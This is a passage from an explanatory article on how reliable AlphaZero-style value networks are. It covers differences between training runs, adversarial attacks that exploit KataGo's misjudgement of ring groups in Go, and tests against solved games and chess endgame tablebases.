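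Leela's developers have trained many networks, but these are not reruns of one experiment. According to Haque (2021), the project's T networks learn from self-play, while its J networks learn from games that T networks have already played. A J network and its parent T network could therefore agree simply because they learned from the same games, and two T networks from different periods could disagree because the developers had changed the design in between.

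### How much a single run changes

A difference between two runs means little unless it is larger than the changes within one run. Those changes are large early in training. McGrath and colleagues had checkpoints from the same run play each other and gave Kramnik a random sample of 100 games from each pairing before he had seen any of their measurements.

Most of what Kramnik noticed concerned how the program judged positions. The checkpoint from step 16,000 had only a crude grasp of material and lost pieces in complicated exchanges. By step 32,000, it handled material soundly but underestimated attacks against its king and overestimated its own attacks. The checkpoint from step 128,000 could accept a sacrifice from the step 64,000 checkpoint, defend, and win with the extra material. These two checkpoints would presumably have scored the position after such a sacrifice very differently, although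 Kramnik was judging games, not raw scores.

The researchers then ran matches from 20 openings that theory regards as equal, ten sharp ("tactical") and ten quiet ("positional"). Each pairing played 1,000 games from each set.

| Pairing | Openings | Later checkpoint won | Drawn | Lost | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 v 32,000 | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 64,000 v 32,000 | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
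| 128,000 v 64,000 | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 128,000 v 64,000 | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The second doubling of training brought less than half the gain of the first. The scores may well have steadied too. For example, the average weight of each type of piece in the raw score settled close to its conventional value after about 128,000 steps.

For the later stages of training, *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou et al., 2019) ranked 56 snapshots from AlphaZero's chess training. It fed the win rate for every pair of snapshots into a model of an evolving population. The whole population uses one snapshot until a rare mutant appears with another, and the mutant takes over with a probability that depends on how well it does against the rest. A snapshot's rating is the long-run share of time the population spends using it.

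The final snapshot, from 99.4% of the way through training, came first with 0.39, and the one from 93.9% came second with 0.22. But the snapshot from 86.4% came fifth, ahead of those from 88.8%, 90.3% and 93.3%. As training went on, some snapshots also dropped out of contention and later returned.

More training did not always give a better player, though the reversals may be slight. The ranking method is meant to run at a setting where a weaker snapshot has almost no chance of displacing a stronger one, so even a small edge in win rate can decide the order, and some of those edges could be luck. The ranking doesn't use raw scores, but it suggests that comparing only the last checkpoint of each run will mix ordinary fluctuation with the effect of the seed.

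### An experiment that would measure the spread

If DeepMind has kept its four chess networks, it could run a first version of the missing test without training anything. Anyone else would need to train several networks with identical settings, probably smaller than AlphaZero's to save money.

Scoring a position takes a single pass through the network, so the test can use tens of thousands of positions. Some should come in equal numbers from the late self-play games of every run, so that no network benefits from having trained on more familiar positions. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* used a pooled set of this kind to compare the value-head errors of agents of different sizes. Others should come from human games, which none of the runs produced. Neighbouring positions are too alike to count separately, so one per game is enough. For each position, every network must receive the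 same seven earlier boards as input.

Rare positions need their own test set. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) examined five seeds of a different kind of self-play system, in a game where players give hints. Results for common types of play agreed well across seeds. Every large disagreement was in a type that made up at most 0.87% of plays. In one such type, the measured effect ranged from 13.9 to 44.8 percentage points across seeds. If AlphaZero behaves similarly, a test on ordinary positions alone would make the runs look more alike than they are. Composed puzzles and tablebase endgames would help, and the endgames would also reveal cases where all the runs agree on a wrong score.

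The test should also include the positions after 3...Nf6 (the Berlin) and 3...a6 in the Ruy Lopez, to show whether the runs that favour the Berlin also score it higher.

**Number of runs.** Boige and colleagues trained AlphaZero from five seeds for each set-up in Connect Four and a small version of Hex. Five runs would give a fair idea of the average spread but could easily miss a less common outcome. If 20% of runs develop differently from the rest, there is a 33% chance that a set of five includes none of them. That chance falls to 11% with ten runs and 1% with twenty, so ten looks like a reasonable compromise.

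Some of the runs should share their initial weights and differ only in the chance elements of their games. This would separate the effect of the random initial weights from the effect of the training that followed. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a similar design for Go and Gomoku (five in a row) in *When Search Teaches Style*. For each of three seeds, they gave three networks identical initial weights, trained them differently, then tested them all on the same positions with 32 simulations per move. They recorded moves, but the same design would work for scores.

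Correlation is a poor measure of agreement between runs because it depends on how widely scores vary across positions, as well as on how much the runs differ. Suppose each run's score is the sum of a part common to all runs, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 across positions, and an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between two runs is then 0.96, which looks like near-perfect agreement. Among balanced positions, where the common part might have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the correlation is 0.5. People most want scores for balanced positions, because lopsided ones are easy to judge without them.

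A better measure is the size of the differences, after allowing for fluctuation within each run. Let B be the average squared difference between the raw scores of two runs for the same position, and let W be the average squared difference between two late checkpoints of one run. The checkpoints should be far enough apart for the fluctuations to be roughly independent. The variance due to the run is then

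σ² = (B − W)/2

If two runs typically differ by 0.10 and two checkpoints by 0.06, then σ² = (0.0100 − 0.0036)/2 = 0.0032, so σ is about 0.057, or 2.8 percentage points of expected score. The result should be broken down by type of position and by how balanced the position is, since a single average could hide large disagreements on a small group of positions.

The researchers should repeat the measurement on search scores, with 800 simulations and then with many more, to find out whether the convergence that Zhou and Riis saw in one position is typical. They should also repeat it at earlier checkpoints. If training moves all runs towards the same values, σ should keep falling between step 128,000 and the end. If σ levels off well above zero, the runs differ in ways that more training of the same kind is unlikely to remove.

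## What happens to the scores when the training games are changed?

Comparing training runs that differ only in their random seed mainly shows how much chance matters, because the runs learn from similar kinds of games. Changing the games is a stronger test of whether scores depend on training history. Researchers have tried this in a small board game and in Go, and they have also found kinds of position that ordinary self-play hardly ever produces. Most measured wins and losses, but some of the Go studies report scores directly.

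### One blocked square

*Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (Tan and Motani, 2022) used a seven-by-seven board with one blocked square. Four in a row wins, and if the board fills up first, the second player wins. The first player can force a win wherever the blocked square is, so every starting position has a game-theoretic value of +1 for that player.

Tan and Motani trained an AlphaZero-style agent for two weeks with the central square, D4, blocked in every game. They then tested it as first player against a conventional program that searches two moves ahead and scores positions with a hand-written formula. With D4 blocked, the agent won all 100 games, even when it played the move its policy head rated highest without searching. When they moved the block one step diagonally, to E5, the agent lost all 100. Raising the search from 100 simulations to 1,000 made no difference.

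The network's input includes a grid that marks the blocked square. That grid never changed during training, so the network could ignore it without increasing the loss.

An agent that trained with the block at either D3 or D4 won all 100 games at E5, although none of its training games had a block there. So did an agent that trained with C3, D3 and D4. That result means less, because Tan and Motani also trained on mirror images of each game, and one mirror image of C3 is E5. A broader test covered all 49 squares, with ten games for each:

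| Squares blocked in training | Wins with 100 simulations | Wins with 1,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| D4 | 28.4% | 74.3% |
| D3, D4 | 62.4% | 84.7% |
| C3, D3, D4 | 90.4% | 98.6% |

Varied training nearly restored perfect play. Even counting mirror images, the last agent had practised on at most nine of the 49 placements, so it must have generalised to most of the others. But Tan and Motani seem to have trained only one agent of each kind, so some of the gap between agents could be due to chance. They also counted wins, which depend on the policy head as well as the value head.

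### Ring-shaped groups in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the whole group by occupying every empty point next to it. Judging a position largely means judging which groups will survive. Most groups branch like a tree, but occasionally one loops round and joins itself. KataGo often misjudges whether such a ring is safe.

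Wang, Gleave and colleagues discovered this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) by training a second program, called an adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time. At the 4,096 visits (roughly, simulations) per move it was using, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Yet a novice among the researchers beat the adversary, which defeats KataGo only by reaching positions that KataGo misjudges.

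In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then fell sharply, often one move before the opponent captured the ring.

Some of that confidence was reasonable. In a game that Wang and colleagues analyse in detail, KataGo's estimate passed 90% before move 10. The adversary had opened badly, so a strong human would also have had a large advantage in that position. KataGo could have saved its ring as late as move 189 and won by a huge margin. The early score was therefore probably right for the position, even though KataGo went on to lose. The score was clearly wrong later, when it stayed high after the ring could no longer escape.

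To isolate the cause, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions. They changed one or two stones to break a ring, while leaving the best move and the safety of every group the same. In the two clearest pairs, the change shifted the final margin by at most one point, but many KataGo networks, scoring the positions without search, gave the two versions very different scores. The ring itself must have caused the difference, because the positions were equally good and about equally complicated.

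Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without any retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero (a separate program from the chess engine) and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero. Those rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat either program. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to exploit the weakness by hand and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move.

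Different teams trained these programs, from different random starts and on different games. Chance led AlphaZero's training runs to different preferences in the Ruy Lopez, but these separate runs led to the same kind of mistake. Networks trained from different seeds could therefore agree closely on ring positions because they all give them the same wrong score.

The details vary, even within one run. Adversaries trained against one KataGo checkpoint did better against it than against another checkpoint from the same run, even when the other checkpoint was weaker.

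### Errors that don't involve rings

Wang and colleagues' earlier adversary exploited a different mistake, about when to pass. A game of Go ends when both players pass, so a player should pass only if the current count is favourable. In 250 games without search, KataGo's raw score after its last move always corresponded to a winning chance above 99.5%, but KataGo won only three of them. On average, its network predicted a win by about 135 points one move before KataGo lost by 86.

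Wang and colleagues also describe a related study in which Timbers and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against a private replica of AlphaZero. The opponent won 90% of games when the replica used its network alone and 65% when the replica also searched with 800 visits. This is the closest evidence about AlphaZero itself, though win rates don't show which positions the replica misjudged.

Lan and colleagues (2022) altered individual positions instead. By adding two carefully chosen moves to a board, they could make KataGo play badly when it searched with fewer than 50 visits, even though its estimated winning chances at 800 visits hardly changed. Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's input includes recent moves, and in these positions KataGo appears to have just played a poor move. Such move histories must be rare in its training games, so KataGo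 may play badly because it has little experience of them, but this lack of experience seldom matters in play.

### Adding the missing positions

From December 2022, David Wu had KataGo start 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions he had selected by hand. This made KataGo much harder for the original adversary to beat. The adversary had won all 50 games against the last 60-block network from before the change, playing at 200 visits per move. In May 2023, it won none of 50 games against the newest 60-block network, which used only 32 visits per move.

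The repair didn't protect the networks against variations of the attack. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the repaired networks, and it began winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with later networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. By then, a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games started from ring positions or similar ones.

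| KataGo network | Visits per move | Wins for a retrained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The rows don't show a trend, because each adversary had a different amount of training and the 100,000-visit figure comes from only 40 games. But every repaired network still misjudged some rings. The new rings differed from the old ones in size, location and contents. People find these differences unimportant, but KataGo's scores evidently depend on them. When Wang and colleagues retrained their adversary, its win rate against the unrepaired network fell from 97.3% to 55.8%.

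Tseng and colleagues also found a new mistake that doesn't involve a ring. It involves the rule against repeating an earlier position, and an adversary exploiting it won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. KataGo's input already marks the moves this rule forbids, so the network received the relevant information but failed to use it.

In a more thorough repair, the researchers trained a KataGo network and its adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the network trained with 18% of its games against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved network. With at least a little search, the network usually beat every adversary it had trained against. But the final adversary still won 42% of games when the network used 65,536 visits. Another adversary, which had played none of the intermediate networks, won 81% of games when the network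 used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. The extra training made the network harder to beat, but the network still could not judge rings reliably in general.

Wu gives a similar account in *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with Go Magic. He says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. Work on particular misjudgements continued through 2025, according to a note in KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a list of networks from outside the main training run.

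In April 2026, the KataGo project began using a new, larger network for self-play. It released networks based on transformers a few months later. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the transformer networks misread complicated fights less often. Nobody seems to have published a test of how often the 2026 networks still misjudge ring groups.

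### Networks trained on deliberately different games

People have trained some KataGo networks on games chosen for a special purpose. The best-documented case concerns problem 120 in Igo Hatsuyoron, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed, and every program people had tried on it had failed because of its unusual shapes and long fights.

Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes how Wu trained a finished KataGo network for another week in 2019. About 70% of the self-play games started from the problem or its variations, and the rest were ordinary games. Wu didn't tell the network which moves or results human analysts preferred.

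The best known human line ended in a win for Black by three points. After the week of training, KataGo found new moves and favoured White by two points, or at least by one. It also rediscovered most of the surprising tactics people had found. Evidently, the same design could learn from different games to score this problem much better, even starting from weights that had failed on it.

KataGo's evaluation was not fully settled. During the week, it kept switching between variations, and it rediscovered one of the strangest key moves only in the last few days. In some lines, its estimates remained far from the results of deeper analysis. Wu called the experiment informal and asked how reliably repeated runs would reproduce its results.

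Training a network for one board size can also make its scores on other sizes less accurate. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes a network that trained for months on nine-by-nine boards from varied starting positions. Its training included many positions that KataGo's main networks had misjudged, and it is much stronger than they are on that size. According to the announcement, it will no longer evaluate other board sizes accurately. Even on nine-by-nine boards, Wu notes that it still gives winning chances of around 70% in many side variations where a player with perfect knowledge would be certain of the result.

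The same list includes a network for boards much larger than the standard 19 by 19. It almost always beats the official networks on boards more than 30 points wide, where they start to play nonsensically. Another network, however, practised only on boards up to 15 by 15 and may still play a 19-by-19 game at the level of a very strong amateur.

Another network is for a lopsided game in which Black starts with 17 to 20 stones, or a whole edge of the board, and tries to stop White from keeping any group alive. A small network optimised for beating superhuman opponents comes with a warning that it may play poorly when behind or in unfamiliar situations. These descriptions support the idea that training games affect which positions a network evaluates well, but none of them compares two networks' scores for the same positions, so they don't show how far individual scores move.

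### Is the cause search, design or missing games?

The raw scores are already wrong before any search, so too little search can't be the original cause of the ring errors. But more search could still correct them. KataGo lost 82% of its games against Wang and colleagues' adversary with a million visits per move, and 72% with ten million.

The search score is an average of raw scores, so it falls only when enough simulations reach the capture or come close to it. If the network rates every earlier position as a near-certain win, thousands of simulations that stop earlier still average to a near-certain win. The researchers examined 25 lost games in which KataGo had used ten million visits. On average, the capture came 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 moves in games where it had searched much less.

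They also tested KataGo on ten positions in which it had chosen a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, it chose a losing move every time, even with a billion visits. Deep search brought AlphaZero's and Leela's scores together in the position that Zhou and Riis compared, but it doesn't reliably correct an error that the network makes throughout the search.

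Tseng and colleagues tested a more plausible cause, the network's design, and found that a transformer had the same weakness. Convolutions work locally, so a network that uses them might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and the rule might fail when the group loops back on itself. A transformer can relate distant points directly. They trained one on its own self-play games, and a retrained adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. At 512 visits, even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5%. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, where distances are short.

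The error can therefore occur without convolutions, though the network's design can affect how large it is. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that mixing transformer layers with residual blocks cut the success rate of the ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%, in a test based on 24 games. Tseng and colleagues note that the ResTNet networks learned from existing games instead of self-play and remained vulnerable. They also say a much deeper transformer might do better.

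A lack of training on the relevant positions explains more of the evidence. In the passing games, the adversary's own network, which is based on KataGo's design, predicted that it would win 98.6% of the time, and it actually won 98.8%. Unlike KataGo, the adversary had trained on such positions. Training KataGo on Wu's hand-picked examples worked against the original adversary, which suggests that a lack of training also explains KataGo's errors with rings.

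The loss function helps explain why rare errors persist. Suppose one training position in 100,000 contains a doomed ring, and the network scores it +1 when the result is −1. The squared error is 4, the largest possible, but it adds only 0.00004 to the average loss, so training does little to correct it. If one position in 1,250 contains such a ring, the same error adds 0.0032, 80 times as much. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out KataGo's additional training targets, but in any loss that averages over positions, an error counts for less the rarer it is.

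Self-play can keep such positions rare. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program playing only itself may explore too little, because its opponent has the same strengths and weaknesses. If neither side can attack a ring effectively, the program seldom loses because it scored a ring wrongly.

Missing experience can't be the whole explanation, because thousands of additional games left many variations unsolved. Wu attributes the problem partly to the ring shape. As a rule of thumb, Go players judge whether an enclosed empty point, called an eye, protects a group by counting how many of the four diagonal points around it the opponent controls. Two or more usually make the eye worthless, but in some rings, eyes that fail this test still keep the group alive. People can also get this wrong at first, but they usually understand the exception after a few examples. KataGo seems to need examples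 of many separate combinations of ring size, eyes and surrounding groups, and there are too many for Wu to add by hand.

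## How accurate are the scores in games where the right answer is known?

In some small games, a program called a solver can compute the game-theoretic value of any position. Researchers can train AlphaZero on such a game and compare its raw scores with the solver's values. This tests the accuracy of the scores directly, which comparing training runs cannot do.

Boige and colleagues measure both value error and regret. The value error is the average of |V*(s) − v(s)|, the distance between the game-theoretic value and the raw score. Regret is the game-theoretic value lost by the chosen move. It is 0 for a best move, 1 for a move that turns a win into a draw, and 2 for one that turns a win into a loss. An error that shifts every score equally adds to the value error but causes no regret, because the ranking of the moves stays the same. When every move wins, even random scores cause no regret.

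### Learning from results or from the next position

Boige and colleagues tested AlphaZero on Connect Four and on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board of hexagons. Connect Four has about 4.5 trillion positions, and a solver can solve each one in less than a second. Hex on a seven-by-seven board has about 10²² positions, and a solver usually takes less than a minute for each. They trained AlphaZero with 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 simulations per move, using five random seeds for each setting.

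They compared it with a simpler method, approximate value iteration (AVI), which has no policy head and does no tree search in training. Both methods used the same network body and learned from the same number of examples, about 600 million. The main difference was what the value head had to predict. AlphaZero's target is the final result of the game. AVI's target for a position s comes from the positions one move later:

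y(s) = max over a of [−v(f(s,a))]

This is the backward-induction recursion with the network's current scores in place of the true values. If a move ends the game, the actual result replaces the score.

Suppose a Hex position has only one winning move, and AlphaZero plays it and wins in 60% of its training games from that position but loses the rest. The average target for the position is then 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. AVI considers every legal move and sets the target from the best one. If the network already scores the position after the winning move at −0.9 for the opponent, the target is +0.9, even in games where the program plays a different move.

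But AVI learns from its own scores, so an error in one position can spread to others. Such methods have a reputation for instability, but all 20 AVI runs in each game trained smoothly. Boige and colleagues suggest that errors may partly cancel because the score changes sign with each move, though they haven't tested this.

AVI ended with a lower value error than AlphaZero in both games, and the gap grew during training. More simulations made AlphaZero's scores more accurate, but even with 512 they were still less accurate than AVI's. The researchers also used AVI's scores in AlphaZero's search while keeping AlphaZero's policy head. This combination made fewer mistakes against the solver at every search budget they tried.

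In direct matches, AVI looked only one move ahead, using at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, while AlphaZero used 512 simulations. With a win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, AVI averaged −0.09 ± 0.04 in Connect Four, a narrow loss, and 0.38 ± 0.09 in Hex, where it won about 69% of its games. A match is a poor test of how accurate the scores are, because a program with less accurate scores can still win by searching more, as AlphaZero did in Connect Four.

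Part of AlphaZero's value error probably comes from its training target rather than a failure to learn. In its training games here, AlphaZero seems to have chosen every move at random, weighted by visit counts. Willemsen and colleagues found a similar advantage for best-move targets in their much smaller test. The effect should be weaker in AlphaZero's chess training, where the program chooses only its early moves at random.

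**Differences between seeds.** The published graphs show the spread between AlphaZero's seeds as shaded 95% confidence bands around the average error, but the text gives no numbers for it. A narrow band would mean that the average error was similar across seeds, but the errors could still have occurred in different positions.

The match results are a rough measure of playing strength. Each of the five pairs had one network from each method, so the margins of ±0.04 and ±0.09 imply standard deviations between pairs of about 0.03 in Connect Four and 0.07 in Hex. Chance alone could produce that much variation between equally strong players in matches of 812 and 256 games, respectively. The matches therefore give no clear sign that strength differed between seeds, which fits what Silver and colleagues reported for AlphaZero's own runs.

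Boige and colleagues also tested AVI's scores in Othello and nine-by-nine Go, for which they had no practical solver. They replaced the raw scores in MiniZero, an open implementation of AlphaZero, with AVI's, and MiniZero played better with the number of simulations kept at 200. AVI's scores therefore have an advantage beyond the two solved games, but nobody has run this kind of test on chess or full-size Go.

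### Perfect play with wrong scores

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check every legal position. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* describes AlphaZero networks that quickly learned to play it perfectly with search, drawing against a perfect opponent. Yet the value head scored some won positions as lost, mostly ones that had rarely or never come up in training.

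This study squares the errors, so its figures aren't comparable with those of Boige and colleagues. The largest possible squared error is 4, for a score of −1 in a won position or +1 in a lost one. A drawn position can't produce an error above 1, so any error above 1 means that the network gave the better score to the losing side. An error above 3 means that the score was also far from zero, for example below −0.73 in a won position. AlphaZero's error was above 3 in about 4% of positions.

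AlphaZero's average error on the positions that tested generalisation was 1.44. This is worse than scoring every position 0, which would give an error of at most 1.

Grupen's doctoral thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), extends this work and also tests the policy head without search. The policy head alone played well below the perfect level that the same program reached with search, so search had been hiding weaknesses in both the policy and value heads.

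To test whether missing experience caused the wrong scores, the researchers trained another AlphaZero whose games began from random legal positions. It had almost no errors above 3. This is good evidence that ordinary self-play had failed to cover some positions, since the network could evidently score them once it had trained on them. The researchers note that random starts don't scale to more complex games, which have far too many positions to visit. Even with accurate scores, the random-start network's policy disagreed with its scores more than ordinary AlphaZero's did.

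### Errors that three networks share

The researchers next looked for bad scores in tic-tac-toe on a four-by-four board. They made AlphaZero play itself 100,000 times, always playing the move with the lowest probability after each search. This led it into positions that normal training would have skipped. The researchers kept the endgame positions with errors above 1.

Three separately trained networks all scored the same 10,241 positions badly. Their average squared error was 2.63, equivalent to scoring a won position at about −0.62 when the correct score is +1.

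The errors shared by all three networks are more plausibly due to a common cause than to chance. A game on this board lasts at most 16 moves, so the 100,000 games contained at most about 1.6 million positions. If the networks had made their errors independently and at equal rates, each would have had to misjudge about 19% of those positions to produce so many shared errors. The required error rate would be even higher in practice, because the researchers kept only endgames and counted each position once. The common cause is presumably that self-play tends to skip these positions. The ring errors in different Go programs also suggest a common cause.

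The count doesn't show how much the networks differed, because the researchers don't report how many positions only one or two of the three misjudged. Those errors would be the most likely to depend on a run's history. The search also selected positions for their large errors, so we can't infer much about ordinary positions from the average error of 2.63. In Connect Four, the same procedure found 52,768 badly scored positions, with an average error of 2.36.

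The researchers' remedy, VISA-VIS, changes training in two ways. The first uses symmetry. For each training position, the program generates rotated and mirrored versions and one with the players' pieces swapped. It compares their scores, allowing for the change of sides, and adds the version with the largest discrepancy to the training data. This concentrates training on positions where at least one score must be wrong.

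With the second change, the program sometimes ignores the search in training games and chooses moves with probabilities based on the raw scores one move ahead. If those scores are wrong, the program reaches positions it would otherwise have avoided, and the results can correct the scores.

| Measure | AlphaZero | With VISA-VIS |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe positions with an error above 3 | about 4% | 0.6% |
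| Average generalisation error, tic-tac-toe | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| Average error, selected 4×4 positions | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| Average error, selected Connect Four positions | 2.36 | 1.29 |

The researchers also measured how far the policy from search differs from one based on the raw scores, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. On the selected four-by-four positions, the divergence fell from 1.41 to 0.33. Training took about as many games as before on the four-by-four board and fewer in Connect Four. The improvement is large, but an average error of 1.20 means the network still often favoured the wrong side. The symmetry step also has less scope in chess, because castling and the direction pawns move rule out most rotations and reflections.

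### Rare positions are easier, but their scores are worse

A rare position might get an inaccurate score because it is hard to evaluate or because the network has rarely seen it. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* separates these two explanations in Connect Four.

When the researchers ranked positions by how often they occurred in AlphaZero's games, the frequencies roughly followed Zipf's law:

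frequency of the nth position ∝ 1/n^α, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0

With α = 1, the thousandth most common position occurs a thousandth as often as the most common one. This is largely because games branch. Every game contains the starting position, but each later position occurs in only some games. Common positions therefore tend to come early and rare ones late, when few moves remain.

Measured against a solver's values in Connect Four, AlphaZero's scores were most accurate in common early positions and grew less accurate as positions became rarer. Larger networks were more accurate overall but showed the same trend. Late positions were much easier for the solver, which needed far less time for rare positions than for common ones. In this game, at least, AlphaZero's accuracy depended more on how much it had practised a position than on how hard the position was to solve.

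This is partly reassuring for chess and Go, because people mostly ask for scores of positions that resemble those in good games. But it also means that a position that is simple for a person can get an inaccurate score.

### When a larger network does worse

In Connect Four, larger networks scored positions at least as well as smaller ones. In checkers and Oware, a board game about capturing seeds, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell, even though a larger network can store more. The Oware networks hadn't reached the limit of good play, since other training settings produced stronger ones.

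In both games, pieces leave the board as play goes on. The number of possible positions first grows and then shrinks, so many games end in the same few, nearly empty positions. These positions are common in the training data even though they come late. Larger Oware networks predicted results better than smaller ones from late positions, but worse from early positions. The early positions matter more for playing strength, because search can easily handle an ending with few moves left.

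As the largest Oware network trained, its error on late positions kept falling. Its error on early positions fell, levelled off, and then rose again towards the end, apparently because the network had lost some of what it had learned about openings.

The researchers think this happens because a large network can become stuck in a state that fits late positions well at the expense of openings. The result of a late position is nearly settled, so its training target hardly changes, and a large network has enough capacity to fit many such positions. The average result of an opening position keeps shifting as the program changes its play.

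The evidence that the network forgets is stronger than the evidence for the proposed cause. These losses measure how well the network predicts the results of its own games, not how closely it matches a solver's values. The researchers didn't isolate the effect of shifting targets, and they say that removing late positions from training wouldn't simply solve the problem. In checkers, the mix of positions also changes more gradually, and the change is harder to link to the loss of strength.

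They note that chess and Go don't narrow the way Oware does. A Go game usually ends with a crowded board, and checkmate can come while many pieces remain, so the failure seen in Oware may not occur in AlphaZero's main games. Still, the Oware result shows that a later checkpoint isn't necessarily more accurate on every position, so a position's score can depend on when training stopped.

### Nim, a game with a simple rule that networks struggle to learn

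In Nim, players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. You can find out who should win by writing the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and counting the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every count even on each turn.

In binary, heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001. The columns contain one, two, two and five 1s, so the player to move can win by removing the whole heap of 9, which leaves zero, two, two and four.

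Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on this game and on versions with six and seven heaps. They counted a raw score as correct if it was positive in a won position and negative in a lost one. The last column of the table follows from the rule for winning.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Correct scores | Positions won for the player to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% | 90% |
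| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | 93.6% |

Zhou and Riis treat 50% accuracy as random guessing and 90% as a good result, but labelling every five-heap position a win would also be right 90% of the time. The 90% alone is therefore weak evidence that the trained network had learned the rule. It had learned more than to label everything a win, since it recognised that taking the heap of 9 leaves the opponent in a lost position. The tests with six and seven heaps used 10,000 randomly chosen positions. Unless that sample contained equal numbers of wins and losses, labelling every position a win would have been far more accurate than either network.

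In the seven-heap starting position, the network gave its leading moves scores near 0, which may be close to the average result of its own games. If neither player can find the winning moves, each wins about half the time, even from positions that one of them should win. The value head then learns to score most positions as even, which doesn't help the search find better moves. Even after four million simulations, the search did not settle on any of the three winning first moves.

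Zhou and Riis attribute the network's errors to parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. Changing one counter can reverse the answer, so a network can't estimate it from part of the position. To test this explanation, they replaced the five-heap network with tables that stored each position separately. The tables chose the right move about twice as often as the policy head, which supports parity as the cause of the errors in moves. But the tables' scores were about as accurate as the value head's, so parity doesn't clearly explain the errors in scores.

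In a variant of the game where each player can take only from certain heaps, parity doesn't matter, and the best plan is to remove one counter at a time. The same kind of network learned this within ten rounds of training.

Chess and Go are much less extreme than Nim. Zhou and Riis point out that a player who sees most of a chess or Go board can usually make a reasonable guess about who is ahead, whereas hiding a small part of a Nim position can make the rest useless. But parity matters in some chess positions, particularly endgames where a player would prefer not to move. Leela's value head could evidently handle a small case, a chess position composed to imitate a small game of Nim. It gave White a 90% chance after the winning move and less than 20% after each of the three alternatives tested.

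### Chess endgames

Endgame tablebases allow a similar test of a full-strength chess program. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on the non-trivial endgames with three or four pieces, counting the kings. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. One network was nearly untrained, with only 60 updates from random play, and the other was the strongest of its series at the time. These are their combined results for 20.6 million four-piece positions:

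| Network | Mistakes by the policy head alone | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With training and search, Leela played these endgames almost perfectly. Its strong network, when using search, made about one mistake in 29,000 positions and none in the three-piece endgames.

The test counted moves, so it doesn't show whether the network's scores were as good as its moves. Haque and colleagues leave the accuracy of the value head to future work, but they give some individual scores. In one position, moving the queen to g1 wins and moving it to a1 only draws. The network scored the position after the move to g1 at +0.35 and the position after the move to a1 at +0.01. The score for the win was far too low, but it was higher than the score for the draw, and the search chose the winning move.

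In a second position, two king moves win and a third only draws. The network scored the winning moves at +0.85 and +0.39 and the drawing move at +0.91. Here the errors ranked the drawing move above both winning moves, and Leela needed about 12,000 simulations to correct the ranking.

There is also some evidence that the network makes more mistakes in rarer types of position. In queen against rook endings, only 3.4% of the test positions were draws. The strong network's policy head made mistakes in 2.0% of those draws but in only 0.15% of the wins. Across the four-piece endings, it also tended to make more mistakes at distances from mate that had fewer positions. But a type of position that is rare in a tablebase can be common in training, and Haque and colleagues haven't yet counted how often each type appeared in Leela's games.

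Four-piece endings are an easy test in chess. *Analysing KataGo*, a later study from the same group, notes that some five-piece endings are far beyond even the strongest Leela network with deep search. The right answer is also known when one side can force checkmate, even with many pieces on the board. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a game against Stockfish in which White can force mate in five moves. Leela's value head put White's winning chances after the correct first move at 63.5%, when the right answer was 100%. A search of more than a million positions didn't find the mate.

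### Go endgames

Exact answers are also available for some full-board Go positions. Near the end of a game, the undecided areas may be separate enough for a solver to analyse each one and combine the results. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used such positions, based on 22 problems in which White wins by half a point with perfect play.

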